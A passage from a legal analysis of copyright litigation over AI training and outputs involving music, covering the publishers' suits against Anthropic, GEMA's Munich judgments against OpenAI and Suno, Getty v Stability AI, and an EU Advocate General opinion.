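The publishers also say Anthropic is undermining a market for training licences, and point to their own deals with Udio and another AI company, Klay Vision. Anthropic says they cannot claim such a market. Judge Chhabria agreed with Meta on this point in *Kadrey*, although there are now more licensing deals to cite.

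A fair use ruling would not settle the claim about copyright management information. Anthropic says the publishers have not shown that any was removed. On September 16, 2026, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a similar claim over an AI coding model in *Doe v. GitHub*, and Anthropic told Judge Lee about the decision the next day, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026).

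### What Judge Lee said at the October hearings

Lee heard the summary judgment arguments in an all-day hearing on October 21, 2026. She seemed open to the argument that training Claude on lyrics was fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. She said AI-produced "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, and wondered how to "slice and dice" the case.

She was less receptive on October 30. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and was frustrated that she could not get clear answers about the categories of outputs at issue. The categories matter because the law may treat them differently:

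- **Lyrics that a user asked for.** These are the publishers' best examples of infringement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified that models shouldn't output copyrighted content because doing so is "against the law".
- **Mash-ups of existing lyrics and other text.** The publishers compare these to unlicensed remixes. They cite *Dr. Seuss Enterprises v. ComicMix*, in which the Ninth Circuit held that a book combining Dr. Seuss with *Star Trek* was not fair use.
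- **New lyrics that copy no particular song.** These matter mainly as evidence of market dilution.

Lee has to follow *ComicMix*, so a mash-up that keeps much of a song's original wording may be hard to defend as fair use, whatever she suggested at the hearing. Judges often use hearings to test arguments, so her remarks are a poor guide to the outcome. She had not ruled by early December 2026. It seems quite possible that she will find that training is fair use but that verbatim outputs infringe.

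### The second case: torrented songbooks

The publishers learned from Alsup's rulings in *Bartz* that Anthropic had used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, to download pirated books. In August 2025 they asked to add claims about this to the first case, and Lee refused in October, according to PayAuthors' *Judge denies music publishers' request to add BitTorrent claims* (2026). They filed a second suit on January 28, 2026.

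The publishers' second suit alleges that Anthropic torrented books of lyrics and sheet music from the pirate libraries LibGen and PiLiMi, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers file a second suit against Anthropic* (2026). The defendants include co-founders Amodei and Benjamin Mann. The publishers also bring claims over training, outputs and copyright management information.

The suit covers 20,517 works, and the publishers are seeking more than $3 billion, based on the $150,000 maximum for each. To collect that much, they would have to prove that they own every work and that Anthropic infringed each one wilfully, and then win the maximum for all of them. Anthropic settled with the book authors for about $3,000 per book. At that rate, it would pay about $62 million for the works in this suit.

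The torrenting claim may be the publishers' strongest, since Alsup held that Anthropic's library of pirated books was not fair use. Lee does not have to follow that ruling, and Chhabria took a more lenient view of Meta's downloads. But a finding that training is fair use would not necessarily protect Anthropic from this claim. In April 2026 Lee refused to pause the second case indefinitely, partly because it raises legal theories that the first does not. She suggested that the parties might litigate a representative group of songs first.

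In August Anthropic and Amodei asked Lee to dismiss parts of the suit. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* (2026) and PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026) describe three targets:

- **The claim over Claude's outputs.** Anthropic said the complaint gave no example of Claude reproducing any of the works.
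- **The claim over copyright management information.** Anthropic argued that the law covers removal only from a complete work, here a full composition, and that the publishers never alleged it had one. That may be hard to square with their allegation that it torrented sheet music.
- **The direct infringement claim against Amodei.** His lawyers said the complaint contained no facts showing that he had copied anything himself. The publishers replied that an executive who directs copying is directly liable, and alleged that he had told employees to torrent from the libraries.

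Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that on November 4 Lee dismissed claims against Anthropic and Amodei but allowed the publishers to amend their complaint. The suit almost certainly continues, because the motions attacked only those three claims. The claims that Anthropic torrented the works and trained on them should still stand, as should the contributory infringement claim against Amodei.

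Permission to amend the complaint suggests Lee thought the publishers might fill its gaps with more facts, though courts grant such permission freely. No amended complaint was known as of early December 2026. To revive the output claim, the publishers will probably need examples of Claude reproducing these songs, which may be harder to find because of the guardrails they negotiated in the first case.

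### Other music suits against Anthropic

BMG sued in March 2026 over 493 compositions. Lee is due to hear Anthropic's motion to dismiss part of that case on February 24, 2027. In August 2026 Sony Music Publishing joined Warner Chappell, Warner's publishing arm, in a suit that accuses Anthropic, Amodei and Mann of torrenting and scraping copyrighted works (Sony Music Publishing, 2026). Round Hill has also sued. Some of BMG's songs also appear in the Concord cases, and Anthropic has suggested that the publishers may dispute ownership with one another.

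## GEMA's Munich rulings against OpenAI and Suno

GEMA has won two judgments from the same panel of judges at the Munich Regional Court I, a first-instance court. The panel ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics on November 11, 2025, and against Suno over the music of six songs on July 31, 2026. In each case it held that a model that has memorised a song contains a copy of it. US judges have yet to decide whether training on songs is fair use.

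### The nine lyrics in the OpenAI case

GEMA sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics to nine well-known German songs, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos", Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". *Munich AI ruling in summary* (2025), published by the Swiss music collecting society SUISA, reports that very simple prompts could get ChatGPT to output complete lyrics.

OpenAI replied that its GPT-4 and GPT-4o models stored no specific texts and only reflected statistical patterns learned in training, according to Chambers' *The historic ruling of the Regional Court in Munich*. It also argued that users were responsible for the outputs and that the text and data mining exception covered any copying.

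The court compared the lyrics in the training data with ChatGPT's answers. According to PwC's *LG München*, it ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex, and concluded that the models' parameters contained the lyrics in reproducible form. EU law gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form". Aera's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* (2026) explains that the court held that this covers even a copy made up of probability values.

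Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich* reports that the court rejected OpenAI's reliance on the text and data mining exception, because the exception covers temporary copying for analysis, not a model's permanent memorisation of lyrics. The distinction makes some sense. Analysing lyrics produces information about them, such as which words songwriters tend to rhyme, which nobody would read instead of the song, whereas a model that can recite the lyrics may replace a licensed source.

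Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) argues that the judgment confirms that developers may rely on the exception if their training does not lead to memorisation. That condition is difficult to meet, because a developer can't easily know in advance which songs a model will memorise. On this reading, rightholders also may not need to have opted out before they sue over a memorised song. Some other commentators took the judgment to mean that the exception never covers AI training.

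The court also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs. Thyagarajan reports in *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright* that simple prompts do not transfer liability to the user. In California, Anthropic is making a similar argument about users' responsibility. The Munich court's reasoning fits a user who types a title and asks for the lyrics, but it would be less convincing for one who pasted in most of a song and asked ChatGPT to finish it.

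The Munich court granted GEMA an injunction and damages, and ordered OpenAI to provide information about its use of the lyrics. It rejected one claim, that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025).

According to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the injunction bars OpenAI from reproducing the lyrics and from storing them on infrastructure in Germany. OpenAI could perhaps comply with the storage ban by running its models outside Germany, but it would still have to stop ChatGPT from giving the lyrics to German users. OpenAI appealed to the Higher Regional Court of Munich, and the appeal was still pending when GEMA won against Suno.

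### The six songs in the Suno case

GEMA sued Suno in January 2025. In *Court rules in favour of music creators*, GEMA says that Suno had ignored repeated requests to license the works. The six songs at issue were "Atemlos", "Daddy Cool", "Rasputin", "Big in Japan", "Forever Young" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". GEMA's claims covered the melody, harmony, rhythm and arrangement, but this time not the lyrics.

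According to SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026), a law firm's account of the full written judgment, each of GEMA's prompts contained only the song's original lyrics, its title and a musical style. GEMA needed between four and 176 prompts per song to get the outputs it used as evidence.

According to the law firm CMS, Suno argued that copyright did not protect the six works, that nobody could recognise them in the outputs, and that its model represented only mathematical relationships. It attributed the outputs mainly to GEMA's prompts. laut.de's *KI-Urteil* (2026) reports that Suno did admit using "Forever Young" during development.

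The judges listened to the songs in court and considered reports from both sides' experts. They refused Suno's request for a court-appointed expert because they considered themselves part of the public familiar with music. They then found that each work was original enough for copyright and that Suno had infringed it in four ways, which Conventus Law lists:

- **Training.** Suno copied the songs in the United States to train its models.
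- **Memorisation.** The model reproduced the songs in Germany by containing them.
- **Offering the model.** Suno communicated the songs to the public by offering a model that contained them.
- **Outputs.** The generated tracks reproduced the songs and communicated them to the public.

The findings about memorisation concern versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno's model, which predate v6. As in the OpenAI case, the court held that the text and data mining exception did not apply. It also held that an output could infringe without being identical to the song if it was a recognisable adaptation.

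The court held Suno responsible for the outputs because GEMA's open-ended prompts did not control their specific content. Suno had a better argument here than OpenAI because GEMA supplied complete lyrics. But as in the labels' tests, lyrics can't account for a matching tune, which must have come from Suno's model.

### How a German court came to apply US fair use

Suno argued that the Munich court had no power to judge training that took place in the United States. SKW Schwarz explains how the court reached the opposite conclusion:

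1. **Jurisdiction.** A German statute lets a collecting society bring all its claims against one infringer in a single court, even if different courts would normally hear them. GEMA could therefore add the US training to its claims about Germany.
2. **Choice of law.** Under an EU regulation known as Rome II, the law of the country where an owner seeks protection governs a copyright claim. The regulation can point to the law of a country outside the EU, so US law governed copying in the United States.
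3. **Finding the law.** The judges researched fair use themselves, partly in the library of a Max Planck Institute in Munich, and declined to appoint an expert on US law.

Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* describes the result as the first European ruling that training entirely outside the EU can lead to copyright liability in Germany. But only collecting societies can bring claims over US conduct in this way, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany*, so a record label could not bring such a claim in Munich over training in Massachusetts.

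The court found that all four fair use factors weighed against Suno. On the first, it held that the outputs did not transform the originals because they closely resembled them. On the second, it found that the outputs used the creative parts of the songs, not just facts or ideas. On the third, it rejected a comparison with software developers who make hidden copies to study how a program works, because Suno's outputs made the songs public.

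On the fourth factor, the court found that Suno's outputs could replace the originals. It cited YouTube tutorials on making cover versions of famous songs with Suno. These tutorials are weak evidence that anyone stopped listening to the originals or buying licences for them. However, the burden was on Suno to show that there was no market harm, and the court held that it had not.

The court distinguished *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, the California rulings on books. Alsup had written in *Bartz* that the case would be different if the outputs infringed, and the Munich judges decided that GEMA's case involved such outputs. Like the publishers suing Anthropic, they treated training and outputs as parts of one use. If Saylor considered the two separately, Suno's outputs would matter less to whether its training was fair use.

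The court weighed the scraping from YouTube against Suno under the first factor. It found that Suno had circumvented YouTube's "rolling cipher" in violation of section 1201 of the US Copyright Act, and treated this as evidence of bad faith. The question of circumvention remains open in both American cases against music generators.

The finding may not persuade an American judge, because the US Supreme Court doubted in *Google v. Oracle* (2021) whether bad faith has any place in fair use analysis. But the Munich court's first-factor finding could still hold without bad faith, since the court also relied on how closely the outputs resembled the songs.

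The ruling does not bind US courts. It is more useful to American publishers than to the labels because it depends on outputs that resemble compositions, not recordings. The publishers that sued Suno in November 2026 could make GEMA's argument more directly than the labels could.

### What Suno has to do, and what GEMA lost

The court ordered Suno to stop using the six works for training in the United States, storing them in the model and offering that model in Germany. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that the penalty applies to each breach. Suno must also give GEMA information about its use of the works since July 1, 2023.

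The court declared Suno liable for damages but did not set an amount. Liability for the US training rests on American law, and even at the statutory maximum of $150,000 per work, damages for six songs would total only $900,000. JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music* reports that GEMA wants a share of Suno's subscription revenue for its members. The ruling is worth more to GEMA as leverage for such a licence than for the damages.

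Once the judgment is final, GEMA may also publish the court's order in the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* at Suno's expense, which is unusual in a German copyright case.

GEMA's claim about outputs failed under the German right of "making available", which requires that people can access a work at a time they choose. The court was not satisfied that they could, since GEMA had repeated one prompt up to 176 times to obtain some outputs. CMS describes this claim as successful, but SKW Schwarz, in a more detailed account, reports that the court dismissed it. The loss made little practical difference because GEMA won under the broader right of communication to the public.

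The judgment was not yet final in August 2026. It is unclear whether Suno has appealed.

### Does a model contain a copy?

Much of both judgments depends on the court's view that a model can contain a song. Critics argue that a model stores only scattered information, which it assembles into text or music when someone enters a prompt. Pinsent Masons notes that copyright experts are divided on this. Wyczik's *Lost in (incidental) memorization* argues that the Munich court mistook incidental memorisation for copying and undermined the text and data mining exception. Okoń's *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law* examines whether a probabilistic encoding that nobody can perceive should count as a reproduction.

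A model may contain copies of works even though it stores numbers. MP3 and JPEG files also consist of numbers and leave out much of the detail in a recording or picture. Each can still be a copy, because software can use it to rebuild something very close to the original.

But a model differs from an MP3 in ways that may matter. An MP3 player produces the same recording every time, whereas a model may produce a song only in response to certain prompts, and only some of the time. The numbers in an MP3 file also belong to one recording, while a model uses the same parameters for many songs, so nobody can simply point to the ones that contain "Atemlos".

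Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, predict that US courts will treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. They find this unsatisfying as policy but consider it the most likely result under current law.

The OpenAI case would probably pass that test, since simple requests produced long passages of lyrics. The Suno case is harder. If GEMA obtained one suitable output in 176 attempts, its success rate was about 0.6%. That is above the 0.1% threshold in Cooper and colleagues' study of memorised books, but that threshold applied to exact matches of 50 tokens. A recognisable melody is a looser match, and more attempts make it likelier that one will resemble the song by chance.

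GEMA's evidence is stronger for the song that needed only four prompts. Coincidence is also a less plausible explanation if an output matches a song's melody, harmony and arrangement together. Still, a higher court might want to know how many of the 176 attempts produced something recognisable, and how often the model produced the same tune without the original lyrics.

The court considered the 176 prompts and held that the public could not reliably get the song on demand, and that the model nevertheless contained the song in reproducible form. Both holdings can be right, since a recording in a locked safe is still a copy. But if ease of extraction decides whether a copy exists, as Lemley and Cooper expect in the United States, the number of prompts would count against GEMA on both points.

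If the Munich court is right, guardrails are only a partial solution, because the song remains in the model's parameters. A developer might have to obtain a licence, train a new model or keep the existing one off German servers.

### The English ruling in Getty Images v. Stability AI

A week before the OpenAI judgment, the High Court in London reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about an image generator. The photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI over its model Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It kept its claim of secondary infringement, which can apply to a company that imports or deals in an "infringing copy" that someone else made.

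Judge Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an infringing copy. But she held that it had to contain a copy of the work, and that Stable Diffusion did not. Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its (secondary) copyright infringement claims* explains that using copies of Getty's photographs to make the model was not enough.

The Getty ruling supports the AI companies less than it first appears to. *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (Sookman, 2025) notes that Getty did not try to show that the model contained its photographs. Getty argued that it didn't need to, because making the model in the UK would have infringed copyright. The judge, Mrs Justice Smith, therefore did not have to decide between competing evidence of memorisation. In Munich, by contrast, GEMA relied on outputs that matched particular songs.

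Both courts could therefore be right. One model may contain a few famous songs, while another contains very few of the millions of photographs it trained on. If an English court had evidence like GEMA's and a German court had evidence like Getty's, their findings on whether the model contains a copy might be reversed.

Smith allowed Getty to appeal in December 2025 because the meaning of "infringing copy" had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software, according to Tobitt (2025) in Press Gazette. Even if Getty wins, Stability may be able to avoid the ruling. Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that the web version of Stable Diffusion runs on servers abroad, so people in the UK can use it without anyone importing the model.

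### What the EU Court of Justice may decide

The Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretations of EU copyright law bind German courts, had not ruled on generative AI by early December 2026. In its first case on the subject, *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian news publisher complains that Google's chatbot Gemini used its articles. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, gave his non-binding opinion on November 3, 2026.

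Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the questions about training because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. He still said that the text and data mining exception generally permits training, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). He warned in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that some of his views on these hypothetical questions were provisional.

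This favours AI companies, but it does not necessarily contradict the Munich rulings, which concern songs that models memorised. In Szpunar's view, the exception also requires that developers have lawful access to the works and do not take them from obviously illegal sources such as pirate libraries (Cornelißen, 2026, *EuGH-Gutachten*). Suno could therefore have trouble relying on the exception for songs it took from YouTube if a court found the downloading unlawful.

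Szpunar concluded that when a chatbot uses a news article retrieved from the web to answer a question, the answer may infringe if it repeats the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. The chatbot's provider would be responsible if such use was inherent in its business model or if the provider had not taken credible and effective measures against it.

That test supports GEMA's position that the company can be liable for what its chatbot writes. It could also protect a company with effective guardrails from liability for an occasional infringing answer. But the case concerns press publishers' special right and articles that Gemini finds online, so it is unclear how far the reasoning would apply to songs a model has memorised.

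The Munich court declined to refer questions to the Court of Justice in either of GEMA's cases. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, it thought the exception so clearly didn't apply in the OpenAI case that no referral was needed. That confidence is harder to justify now that Advocate General Szpunar has read the exception broadly. The judges hearing OpenAI's appeal could wait for the judgment in *Like Company*, but it may not help them much if the Court of Justice follows his advice and leaves the training questions unanswered.
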